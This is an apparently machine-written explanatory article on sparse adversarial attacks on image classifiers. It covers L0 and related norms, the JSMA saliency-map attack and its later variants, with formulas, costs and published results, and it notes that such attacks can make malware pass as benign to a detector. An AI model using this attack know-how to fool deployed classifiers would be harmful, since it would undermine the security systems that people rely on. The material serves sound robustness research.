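# Sparse adversarial attacks: saliency-map, DeepFool-style and L1 methods that change few pixels

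## What a sparse attack changes and how the change is counted

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial attack alters a picture that the classifier labels correctly so that it mislabels the result, although a person would still give it the original label. Most attacks change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A sparse attack changes only a few pixels, often by as much as the image format allows.

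Sparse changes are of interest partly because they resemble things that happen to real images. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) compares them to failing pixels, a sticker, or dirt on a windshield, and *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) compares them to raindrops reflecting sunlight on a stop sign. These are analogies, not experiments. A sticker covers neighbouring pixels and has to work from several distances and angles, whereas a typical sparse attack changes scattered pixels in a stored file. Malware detection fits the mathematics better, because the detector's input is a list of a program's features, and the attacker can alter only some of them without breaking the program. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that an adversary has entirely defeated the detector if slight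 modifications make a file pass as benign while it remains malicious. For such features, the number of altered entries is a natural measure of effort, and the size of each alteration may mean very little.

### From pictures to scores

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three, for red, green and blue, for a colour image. The numbers here run from 0 to 1. Image files usually store them as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so one step in a file is 1/255 on this scale. Papers on sparse attacks often use three datasets. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels and 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains photographs that are usually used at 224 × 224, or 50,176 pixels.

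The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, so it is zero wherever nothing changed. Its support is the set of pixels where it is not zero. An attack must keep every altered value within the valid range, a requirement called the box constraint.

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class and picks the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. If the correct class is "cat" with a logit of 7.1, and "dog" is next at 5.3, the margin is 1.8. An attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another.

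An attacker can choose which input numbers to change by using the gradient of the margin, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each number. Taking the gradient of every class score gives a table called the Jacobian, which has 10 × 3,072 entries for a ten-class CIFAR-10 model. Papernot, McDaniel, Jha and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, call the Jacobian the forward derivative and base their saliency-map attack, JSMA, on it.

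However, derivatives describe the effects of small changes, not the large ones a sparse attack makes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of adding one fully altered pixel partway through a search. The correlation between the predicted and true change in margin was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

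A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the scores or label the model returns for altered images. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack must reach a chosen class, so its results depend on the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach and the hardest.

### Four measures of the same change

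To say how large a perturbation is, one needs a rule that turns thousands of numbers into one. Four are in common use:

- The L0 norm is the number of entries changed, whatever the size of each change.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry.

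L0 is not a true norm. Doubling a perturbation must double its norm, and it leaves the count of changed entries where it was.

A dense perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image might change all 3,072 values by 8/255, a common limit in L-infinity tests. A sparse one might change all three channels of five pixels by the full range, so that 15 values change by 1 each.

| Measure | All 3,072 values by 8/255 | Five pixels by the full range |
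|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 3.87 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 15 |
| L0, in pixels | 1,024 | 5 |
| L0, in channel values | 3,072 | 15 |

The dense perturbation is smaller in L-infinity and L2, while the sparse one is smaller in L1 and L0. The values in the sparse column are upper bounds, because a channel can change by a full 1 only if it started at 0 or 1. A mid-grey pixel can change by only half that in each channel. The five-pixel attack is not allowed under a limit of 8/255 on each value, nor is the dense attack under a limit of five pixels.

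Calling a model "robust" therefore means little without specifying the norm. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which uses ensembles of attacks to evaluate robustness, has a separate CIFAR-10 ranking for each of the four norms, and a different entry leads each one. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the four norms faithfully models human sight.

### Pixels or channel values

On colour images, L0 can mean two different counts. If δ_ij is the change to channel j of pixel i, the channel count is the number of pairs (i, j) with δ_ij ≠ 0, and the pixel count is the number of pixels with a change in at least one of their three channels.

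Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and they do not consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour plane but not another. JSMA counts each channel separately, so they use both counts when comparing against it. The code for their attack, *l0 attack*, offers the channel count as a setting but marks it "not recommended". Croce and Hein also count pixels, as do Zhong and Liu (2024) in *Sparse-PGD*. The L0 distance in *Foolbox* (2017), a toolbox for running attacks, instead counts every array entry that differs, which on an ordinary colour array means counting channel values.

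In a colour image, an attack can alter up to three times as many channel values as pixels, because each pixel has three channels. The percentage of altered channel values therefore does not determine the percentage of altered pixels. Papernot and colleagues report that JSMA altered 4.02% of the input features on average. They used grey MNIST digits, where each pixel is one feature, so this means about 32 of 784 pixels. In a CIFAR-10 image, 4.02% of the features would be about 123 channel values, which could lie in as few as 41 pixels (4% of the image) or as many as 123 (12%).

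Percentages are also hard to compare across image sizes. CornerSearch, the black-box attack that Croce and Hein introduced, needed to change a median of 2 pixels on CIFAR-10 (0.2% of the image) and 50 on a subset of ImageNet (0.1%). The percentage halves even though the number of changed pixels grows 25-fold. To be usable, a result must include the count, the unit and the image size.

### Fewest pixels, or success within k

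Sparse attacks solve one of two problems, which Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, sets side by side for norms in general. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision:

minimise ‖δ‖₀ such that the class of x + δ differs from the class of x, and x + δ stays in the box.

The answer is a distance, from the image to the decision boundary, in pixels. A fixed-budget attack receives a limit k and looks for any success within it, usually by raising the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse:

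maximise loss(x + δ) such that ‖δ‖₀ ≤ k, and x + δ stays in the box.

Papers on the first problem normally report a success rate and the mean or median number of pixels changed. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack reaches its goal. Croce and Hein attack only images that the classifier already labels correctly. Modas and colleagues use a slightly different measure, the fooling rate, which is the share of all images in the dataset whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

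The usual measure for the second problem is robust accuracy at k, the share of all test images that the classifier gets right both with and without the attack. A lower value means a stronger attack. If the ordinary accuracy is A and the attack's success rate on correctly classified images is s, robust accuracy is A × (1 − s). For example, a model with 90% accuracy has a robust accuracy of 9% under an attack with a 90% success rate.

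A success rate without a pixel limit can be misleading. On the ImageNet subset, Croce and Hein attacked 89 correctly classified images. SparseFool, the attack of Modas and colleagues, succeeded on all of them, with a median of 101 pixels. CornerSearch, which could change up to 1,000 pixels, succeeded on 93.26%, with a median of 50. With a limit of 100 pixels, however, SparseFool succeeded on only 49.4% and CornerSearch on 64.0%. One could predict SparseFool's lower rate from its median, because the median of an attack that always succeeds is roughly the pixel limit at which it succeeds on half the images. Means and medians over successes alone are also biased, because they omit the images on which the attack failed, which are probably the hard ones.

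A minimum-norm attack returns a pixel count for every image, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every k, which is the share of images that needed more than k pixels. Croce and Hein's fixed-budget attack, PGD₀, needs a separate run for each k. But an attack designed to shrink the perturbation may do worse at the particular k being tested, by an amount that depends on the model and the budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared σ-zero, a recent minimum-norm attack, with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of fixed-budget attacks. At 20 pixels on the nine robustly trained CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero left a robust accuracy of 19% to 37%, and the ensemble left 5% to 14%. At 50 pixels on ImageNet, the two were within 1.3 points of each other on three of five models, and σ-zero was ahead on one of those three.

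A successful attack proves that a perturbation of that size exists, but a failed attack does not rule one out. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a measured pixel count is an upper bound on the true minimum.

### Why nobody computes the true minimum

The minimum number of pixels to change is easy to find when the margin is a weighted sum of the inputs, because each pixel then contributes independently. To find the smallest set, one calculates the most that each pixel can lower the margin within the box, then changes the pixels in descending order of that amount until the margin is negative.

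In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the others, so the sorting argument fails. Trying every combination is impractical beyond one or two pixels. CornerSearch begins by setting each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours, which takes 8,192 trial images on CIFAR-10. Testing every pair of pixels this way would take about 33.5 million images, and every set of five about 3 × 10¹⁷.

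Modas and colleagues note that the L0 problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the input size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The hardness can be shown with exact cover by 3-sets, a standard NP-complete problem. Given 3m objects and a collection of triples of them, the task is to decide whether some m of the triples contain every object exactly once. The corresponding classifier has one input entry per triple, all starting at 0. For each object, the network adds up the entries of the triples that contain it and takes the distance of that sum from 1. The margin is the total of these distances minus ½, which a small neural network can compute.

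The margin can fall below zero only if every object's sum is nonzero, so the changed entries must cover all 3m objects. Each triple covers three objects, so at least m changes are needed, and exactly m are enough only when no two of the triples overlap. In that case, setting the m entries to 1 brings the margin to −½. An attack that always found the fewest entries to change would therefore solve the puzzle. This worst-case result means we should not expect an efficient exact method for networks in general, but it does not show that the problem is hard for a given photograph and trained network.

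Ordinary gradient descent cannot directly minimize the number of nonzero entries in a perturbation, because that number stays constant under small changes to those entries and jumps when one reaches zero. The set of allowed perturbations is also not convex, because the midpoint between two one-pixel changes at different places is a two-pixel change.

Attackers have got around this in two main ways. The first is greedy selection, used by JSMA, which scores the pixels by their predicted effect, changes the best one or two, recomputes and repeats. It is simple, but a poor early choice can misdirect the rest of the search. The second replaces L0 with L1, which is convex and tends to give solutions with few non-zero entries when the decision boundary is close to flat. Zhong and Liu stress that L1 does not guarantee sparsity. An L1 budget of 15 allows both the five-pixel perturbation in the table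 and a change of about 1.2 steps out of 255 to every value in the image.

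## Choosing pixels with a saliency map

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) perturbs an image two pixels at a time. Researchers first used saliency maps to show which pixels a classifier relies on for a given class. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015, in print 2016) instead used such a map to choose which pixels to alter. The attack is targeted and white-box, but it does not require the network's training data.

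The version that Papernot and colleagues ran on handwritten digits goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image and put every pixel in a search set, Γ.
2. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
3. Score every pair of pixels in Γ by how much changing both would help the target class.
4. Change both pixels of the best pair by a fixed step, θ.
5. Remove from Γ whichever of the two now stands at 0 or 1.
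6. Stop if the network outputs the target class, if the number of changed pixels has reached the limit, or if Γ is empty. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Because the attack recomputes the Jacobian in every round, each choice takes account of the changes already made.

### From derivatives to a score

Training a network also relies on derivatives, but those describe how a loss responds to the weights. JSMA needs the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues work out layer by layer with the chain rule. If neuron p in layer k has weights w, bias b and activation function f, its derivative with respect to input i is

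∂h_{k,p}/∂x_i = f′(w · h_{k−1} + b) × (w · ∂h_{k−1}/∂x_i),

where h_{k−1} is the output of the layer below. One starts at the first layer and repeats the step up to the output. The method requires a network without loops and activation functions that have derivatives.

The same paper shows why the derivatives are useful with a toy network that has two inputs and learns logical AND, so it should output 1 only if both inputs round to 1. The network outputs 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). A change of 0.06 in one input therefore moves the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The slope is small where either input is close to 0, and a small change there barely affects the output, so JSMA uses the derivatives to find inputs with steep slopes.

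To turn the derivatives into a score, write a_i for the derivative of the target's score with respect to input i, and b_i for the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. The adversarial saliency map for increasing an input is

S⁺_i = 0 if a_i < 0 or b_i > 0; otherwise S⁺_i = a_i × |b_i|.

An input gets a positive score only if raising it lifts the target and lowers the other classes taken together. The map for decreasing an input reverses both conditions:

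S⁻_i = 0 if a_i > 0 or b_i < 0; otherwise S⁻_i = |a_i| × b_i.

These formulas are a heuristic, and they differ from what the attacker wants in two ways. First, multiplying favours inputs whose two effects are of similar size. An input with a = 4 and b = −4 scores 16, while one with a = 8 and b = −1 scores 8, although the second widens the gap between the target and the sum of the rest by more (9 per unit of change instead of 8). Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, ranked pixels by the difference a − b instead and got slightly better accuracy. Second, b_i adds up the effects on all the rival classes, although the target only has to overtake the highest of them.

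### Why JSMA scores pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack adds up the derivatives of two pixels and applies the conditions to the totals. For pixels p and q it computes α = a_p + a_q and β = b_p + b_q, and chooses the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α > 0 and β < 0. Papernot and colleagues give an example in which one pixel makes up for the other's flaw:

| | Target's derivative | Sum for the other classes | Score |
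|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

The first pixel fails on its own because it slightly raises the other classes, and the second fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they score 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

Larger groups would make the selection criteria even easier to meet, but an MNIST image has about 80 million triples of pixels to search, compared with some 307,000 pairs. Because the method selects pixels in pairs, it changes at least two if it changes any. Papernot and colleagues show 90 altered digits, one for each combination of original and target class. The smallest change altered 0.26% of the pixels, or one pair, and the largest altered 13.78%, or 54 pairs.

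### The step, the limit and the lack of a way back

The step θ is normally +1, which turns any chosen pixel fully white. Papernot and colleagues tried smaller and negative steps, and both increased the number of pixels the attack had to change. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, later tried steps of 0.1 with a cap of 0.5 on the change to any pixel. With these settings, every version of the attack they tested produced perturbations with a smaller L2 norm but changed more pixels.

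The limit, which the paper writes as Υ, is the largest percentage of pixels the attack may alter. At two pixels a round, it allows

⌊784 × Υ / 200⌋ rounds.

The main experiment used Υ = 14.5, which gives 56 rounds and 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. Papernot and colleagues chose this limit because a higher one barely raised the success rate, and they found in tests with human participants that digits become hard to read at the same 14.29%.

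With full steps, a pixel leaves the search as soon as the attack changes it. Each round therefore takes slightly less computation than the last, and the attack must end, after at most 392 rounds on MNIST. However, the attack cannot undo a poor choice. A pixel that looks useful in the first round may contribute nothing by the last, once other changes have altered the derivatives, yet it stays white and counts towards the number of pixels changed. Each run also moves pixels in one direction only, so JSMA cannot combine brightened and darkened pixels.

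A JSMA pixel count is therefore often well above the minimum. In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner compared JSMA with their own attack, which starts with every pixel free to change and then fixes pixels one after another. For a randomly chosen target on MNIST, their attack needed 16 pixels on average, while JSMA needed 45 or 56, depending on the version. An extra step after a successful JSMA attack, not part of the published method, can reduce the number of altered pixels. It restores them one by one and keeps every restoration that leaves the image in the target class. This takes little compute, one run of the network per altered pixel, and can lower the count but never raise it.

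### Logits or probabilities

JSMA can differentiate either the logits or the softmax probabilities. Papernot and colleagues use the logits, which they call the last hidden layer. They argue that softmax introduces extreme variations to make the outputs sum to 1, and that the resulting extreme derivatives make the saliency map less accurate. They say the logits gave better results but report no figures for the comparison.

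The choice between logits and probabilities affects the saliency map as well as numerical precision. Probabilities sum to 1, so any increase in the target's probability is matched by an equal decrease in the total for the other classes, and b_i = −a_i. Any pixel that meets the condition on the target then also meets the condition on the other classes. The score S⁺ becomes a_i squared, and the best pair is the two pixels with the largest a_i. The argument for pairs therefore holds only for logits. Wiyatno and Xu write the maps in terms of probabilities but still explain pairs by saying that the sum over the other classes often sets a single pixel's score to zero. With probabilities, that happens only where the target's own derivative is negative.

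The two versions also rank pixels differently. If P_k is the probability of class k and z_k its logit, the derivative of the target's probability is

∂P_t/∂x_i = P_t × (∂z_t/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k × ∂z_k/∂x_i).

The factor P_t is the same for every pixel, so it does not affect their order. Inside the bracket, each class's derivative is weighted by its current probability. If the network assigns 99% probability to the digit 7, the bracket is close to the target's derivative minus the derivative for 7, which measures how quickly changing the pixel closes the gap between the two logits. When JSMA uses logits instead, a very unlikely class counts as much as the most likely one. Carlini and Wagner describe a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA on logits will not brighten that pixel if it is scored alone, even though raising the unlikely class would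 not hurt the attack.

By this reasoning, using the probabilities should give the shorter attack, and most of the measurements support this. The table shows the average number of changes JSMA made in two sets of tests on ordinary networks. Fashion-MNIST contains grayscale images of clothing that are the same size as the MNIST digit images.

| Test | Dataset | Probabilities | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|
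| Carlini and Wagner, easiest target | MNIST | 17 | 20 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 20 |
| Carlini and Wagner, random target | MNIST | 45 | 56 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 110 | 58 |
| Carlini and Wagner, hardest target | MNIST | 100 | 180 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 240 | 150 |
| Wiyatno and Xu, easiest target | MNIST | 17.9 | 52.0 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 17.5 | 45.1 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 15.5 | 42.2 |

In the tests by Wiyatno and Xu, using logits rather than probabilities roughly tripled the number of changes on every dataset. Carlini and Wagner found a smaller increase on MNIST and a decrease on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network had badly overfitted its training images, which tends to make a network overconfident, so the derivatives of the probabilities may have been too small to be useful on some images. This is a guess, and it would not explain why the two teams' logit versions differ so much on MNIST, at 20 changes against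 52. The teams also selected images differently. Wiyatno and Xu attacked only images that the network classified correctly, while Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network was 80% accurate, so about a fifth of the images probably needed no change to reach the easiest target.

The names of the versions are also easy to confuse. Carlini and Wagner use "JSMA-F" for JSMA on probabilities and "JSMA-Z" for JSMA on logits. Wiyatno and Xu use the same letters, but their dash is a minus sign, so "JSMA-F" darkens pixels and "JSMA+F" brightens them.

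The extreme derivatives that worried Papernot and colleagues do become a problem when P_t is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Defensive distillation causes this. In this training method, a second network learns from the first one's probabilities, and both divide their logits by a "temperature" T, for instance 100, during training. The second network is then used without the division, so its logits are far larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network.

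In the original MNIST tests of the defence, JSMA's success rate dropped from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. The testers told Carlini and Wagner that these attacks had used probabilities. With logits that large, the probabilities of the wrong classes and their derivatives are often exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so JSMA has nothing to rank. In the short paper, Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T again before applying softmax and ranked pixels by the difference described above. The attack then reached its target in 96.4% of attempts, changing 36.4 pixels on average. They could also choose one pixel at a time without losing accuracy, as expected with a map made of probabilities.

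Researchers disagree about whether the plain logit version works against distillation. Carlini and Wagner report that it fails because the larger logits magnify the weight it gives to irrelevant classes. Wiyatno and Xu succeeded with it on every MNIST digit, changing 37.1 pixels on average, while the probability version succeeded on 0.1%. They set no limit on the number of pixels and counted only the easiest target for each image, which may partly explain the disagreement. Before interpreting a low JSMA success rate as robustness, a tester should at least check that the derivatives are not zero.

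### The digit experiment

The main experiment in the 2015 paper attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for recognizing digits. This version had two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, each followed by a layer that shrinks the picture, then a fully connected layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

In a first trial, Papernot and colleagues took one digit from each class and set no limit on the number of changes. JSMA got the network to classify each digit as each of the other nine, by brightening pixels and, in a separate run, by darkening them. They also started from a blank image and brightened pixels until the network classified it as a chosen digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5 the result looked like the digit, which they took as a sign that the maps find the inputs that matter for a class. Carlini and Wagner repeated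 the blank-image test with their own attack, and none of their digits were recognisable. A network can therefore classify an image as a digit without the digit's shape being there, so some of JSMA's changes were unnecessary.

The full test used 10,000 digits each from the training, validation and test data. With nine targets per digit, that made 270,000 attacks. Each attack changed pixel values in steps of +1 and could alter at most 14.5% of the pixels.

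| Source of the digits | Success rate | Pixels changed, successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 97.05% | 4.03% |
| Validation data | 97.19% | 4.01% |
| Test data | 97.05% | 4.03% |

Successful attacks on the test data changed about 32 pixels on average, which takes 16 rounds. Including the roughly 3% of attacks that failed raises the average share of changed pixels to 4.45%. The network was no harder to fool on digits it had trained on than on new ones.

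In every case, the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels was higher for digits altered by the attacks than for unaltered ones, as one would expect when isolated white dots appear on a black background. Papernot and colleagues suggest using this to detect the attack, but warn that there is no reason to count on it in other settings. A photograph with fine texture, for example, already has large differences between neighbouring pixels.

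Darkening pixels was less successful, reaching the target in 64.7% of 9,000 attacks and changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. This lower average covers only the easier two-thirds of the attacks, so it does not show that darkening is more efficient. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing bright pixels takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. Darkening may also succeed less often because most of an MNIST image is already black, which leaves fewer pixels to darken than to brighten.

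Darkening did better in Wiyatno and Xu's tests, where it succeeded on every image when the attack used probabilities, had no pixel limit and aimed for the easiest target. It needed slightly fewer pixels than brightening on MNIST (16.9 against 17.9) but nearly twice as many on Fashion-MNIST (32.3 against 17.5), and it needed more changes on CIFAR-10 (19.3 against 15.5). The 64.7% thus reflects the demand for nine different targets as much as it reflects darkening itself.

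Papernot and colleagues also trained a new network to resist the attack by adding 18,000 altered digits to the training data, then attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average share of pixels changed rose by 37.5%, which would raise the average number changed from about 32 to about 43. They call the analysis preliminary. The test also favoured the defence, because it used the same attack that had produced the extra training data.

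### Hard and easy digits

The results differed greatly between digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into another digit, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. The targets with the lowest success rates also required changing the most pixels, and 1 required the most of all.

The direction of the change partly explains why some combinations of original and target class are harder than others. An attack that only brightens pixels can add strokes to a digit but cannot erase any, so making an 8 should be easier than making a 1. Consistent with this, Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classified an all-white image as an 8 and an all-black one as a 1. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that, in the difficult combinations, most of the extra pixels were needed to make the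 network stop predicting the original class. Getting from there to the target took about the same number of pixels for all combinations. The network was also more confident about some classes than others, which fits this finding.

To put a number on the difficulty of turning class s into class t, they define its hardness as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. In practice, one runs the attack under several pixel limits, notes τ and ε for each, and adds up the area under the line that joins the points. Papernot and colleagues used nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels (roughly 2 to 300), with 9,000 attacks at each.

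Suppose that as the limit on changed pixels rises from 1% to 3% to 5%, an attack on some combination succeeds 20%, 60% and then 100% of the time. The hardness, in percentage points, is 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.4. If success instead stops at 60% however high the limit, the second strip has no width and the hardness is only 0.8. The combination then looks three times easier, even though the attack fails on it 40% of the time. This is less of a problem with high limits such as 38.3%, because most attacks eventually succeed, but it is still best to report the final success rate beside the hardness.

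Hardness is known only after the attacks. For a prediction in advance, Papernot and colleagues propose the adversarial distance between an image X and a target t:

A(X, t) = 1 − (number of inputs with a positive score in the saliency map) / (number of inputs).

The attacker computes the map once, on the unaltered image. The distance is the fraction of inputs without a positive score, so it is 0.9 if a tenth of the inputs have one. A value near 1 is supposed to indicate a difficult target. The experiments used pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, as the attack does. Averaged over 1,000 digits, the distances varied across class combinations in a pattern that resembled that of hardness, though the comparison was by eye. The smallest distance over a large set of images and targets was also suggested as a measure of a whole network's robustness.

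The distance has turned out to be a poor measure of robustness, because it counts the pixels that would help an attack and ignores how much each would help. An image that can be misclassified by changing one pair of pixels can therefore score as more robust than an image with hundreds of pairs that each have little effect. The distance also depends only on derivatives at the original image. On a defensively distilled network, a saliency map computed from probabilities may be all zeros, which gives a distance of 1, the score for perfect robustness. Yet Carlini and Wagner's modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against such a network.

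### What the pair search costs

On MNIST, the attack could produce each altered digit in under a second on 2015 hardware. Building the saliency map was the slowest part because n inputs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Image | What the attack pairs | Pairs in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 pixels | 306,936 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 channel values | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 channel values | about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ |

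An average successful attack on MNIST takes 16 rounds and scores about 4.7 million pairs in total. A single round on the ImageNet photograph would score about 2,400 times as many, and storing those scores as 32-bit numbers would take 45 gigabytes. Pairing whole pixels would still leave 1.3 billion pairs and would require a rule for combining the three channels.

Carlini and Wagner ran into this limit. They used the JSMA code in CleverHans, a library of attacks, and made it 50 times faster without changing its accuracy. They still could not run the pair search on ImageNet, because their network took images of 299 × 299 pixels and they estimated the work at 2³⁶ operations a round. Without pairs, they say, the success rate drops dramatically. They therefore reported JSMA as failing every time on ImageNet. The 0% in their results table marks an attack that needed too much computation to run,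 though later readers might take it for a measured success rate.

Much of this computation is avoidable. With probabilities, as shown above, the best pair is the two pixels with the largest derivative for the target, which can be found in a single pass through the list. With logits, the search can discard any pixel for which at least two other pixels have both a higher a and a lower b. Such a pixel can't be in the best pair, because swapping it for one of those two would raise the score. The search then has to pair only the remaining pixels, and it finds the same pair as the full search. The number of remaining pixels varies between images but can be a small fraction of the total.

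## Later saliency and elimination attacks

JSMA needs a target class, moves every pixel in the same direction, counts unlikely classes as heavily as likely ones and normally takes the full step. It also never undoes a change to a pixel. Any of these traits can make it change more pixels than necessary, and later attacks each altered one or two of these traits.

### Dropping the target and the direction

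An attacker who will accept any wrong class has to run JSMA nine times on a ten-class model to find the easiest target. Wiyatno and Xu proposed an untargeted version that lowers the true class's score instead. It applies the map S⁻ to the true class when brightening pixels and S⁺ when darkening them, and it stops at the first misclassification.

Their Maximal JSMA chooses the direction as well. In every round it computes α and β for each pair of pixels and each class, including the true one, and picks the combination with the largest −αβ. It then moves both pixels in the direction that raises the chosen class's score, or lowers it if that class is the true one. With small steps the attack could brighten a pixel in one round and darken it in the next, so it keeps a record of past moves and drops any pixel whose direction reverses.

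The table shows the average number of changes on ordinary networks. Each attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images. The attacks in the JSMA and untargeted rows brighten pixels. The JSMA averages count only the easiest target for each image.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, probabilities | 17.9 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Untargeted, probabilities | 18.8 | 18.9 | 18.6 |
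| Maximal, probabilities | 14.1 | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| JSMA, logits | 52.0 | 45.1 | 42.2 |
| Untargeted, logits | 20.0 | 19.6 | 22.6 |
| Maximal, logits | 15.3 | 22.0 | 25.7 |

With probabilities, Maximal JSMA changed fewer pixels than targeted JSMA only on MNIST. Its main advantage is that one run replaces nine targeted runs, although each round scores ten classes instead of one. The reduction in pixel changes was much larger with logits, where removing the fixed target cut the number of changes by about half or more. This is probably because the true class has its own factor in the score, whereas in targeted JSMA it is one of nine terms in a sum.

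On CIFAR-10, Maximal JSMA changed slightly more values than the untargeted attack that could only brighten pixels. Having more possible moves can hurt a greedy attack if its scores are misleading, and these scores don't account for how far a pixel can move. A pixel at 0.2 can rise by 0.8 but fall by only 0.2, yet the map scores both moves by the derivative alone. This matters less on MNIST, where most pixels are fully black or white.

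The added freedom of Maximal JSMA does not help when the derivatives vanish. On a defensively distilled MNIST network, the attack succeeded on 0.1% of the digits using probabilities and on all of them using logits, changing 14.7 pixels on average. Logits are therefore the safer choice when the defence is unknown.

### Unlikely classes and pixels with little room

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) starts from a case where JSMA on logits goes wrong. A network gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 and all others 0, and the attacker wants the class at 0.49. That class only has to overtake the one at 0.5, but JSMA sums the derivatives of all the rival logits with equal weight, including those of classes whose probability is already 0.

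As an illustration with made-up derivatives, suppose there are four classes and two pixels. Each pixel raises the target's logit by 2 per unit of change and has no effect on the class at 0.01.

| | Leading class (0.5) | Impossible class (0) | JSMA score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | −4 | +5 | 0 | 4 |
| Pixel B | +3 | −8 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose brightening pixel A narrows the gap between the target class and the leading class by 6 per unit, while brightening pixel B widens it by 1. JSMA still picks B, because it rejects any pixel for which the derivatives of the rival classes have a positive sum, and that sum is +1 for A and −5 for B.

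Weighted JSMA multiplies each rival's derivative by that class's probability before adding them up:

b^W_i = Σ_{k≠t} P_k × ∂z_k/∂x_i.

The score is a_i × |b^W_i| if a_i is positive and b^W_i is negative, and zero otherwise. For pixel A, b^W is 0.5 × (−4) = −2, so the score is 4. For pixel B, b^W is +1.5, so the score is zero. The same weights appear in the derivative of the target's probability in the previous section, so any pixel that meets both conditions raises that probability, at least for a small change, which is not guaranteed with JSMA on logits.

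Taylor JSMA also accounts for how much each pixel can still brighten. It multiplies every derivative by that amount, 1 − x_i, so the saliency map uses predicted changes instead of slopes. Because both factors of the score include 1 − x_i, a pixel at 0.9 scores only a hundredth of what a black pixel with the same derivatives would. When the attack scores pairs, it scales each pixel's derivatives by that pixel's own 1 − x_i before adding them.

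Combey and colleagues attacked the correctly classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, targeting each of the nine incorrect classes. All attacks changed values in pairs, took full steps, and could change at most 112 pixels on MNIST or 112 channel values on CIFAR-10. The averages include only successful attacks.

| Attack | MNIST success | Pixels | CIFAR-10 success | Channel values | Time for 1,000 MNIST images |
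|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 | 3,964 s |
| Weighted | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 | 3,092 s |
| Taylor | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 | 2,797 s |

The averages probably understate the savings, since the newer attacks also succeeded on harder images that JSMA's average leaves out. The newer attacks save time by needing fewer rounds, but this advantage disappears when the attacks process 1,000 images as one batch. All three then took about 250 seconds, because a batch runs until its slowest image is done.

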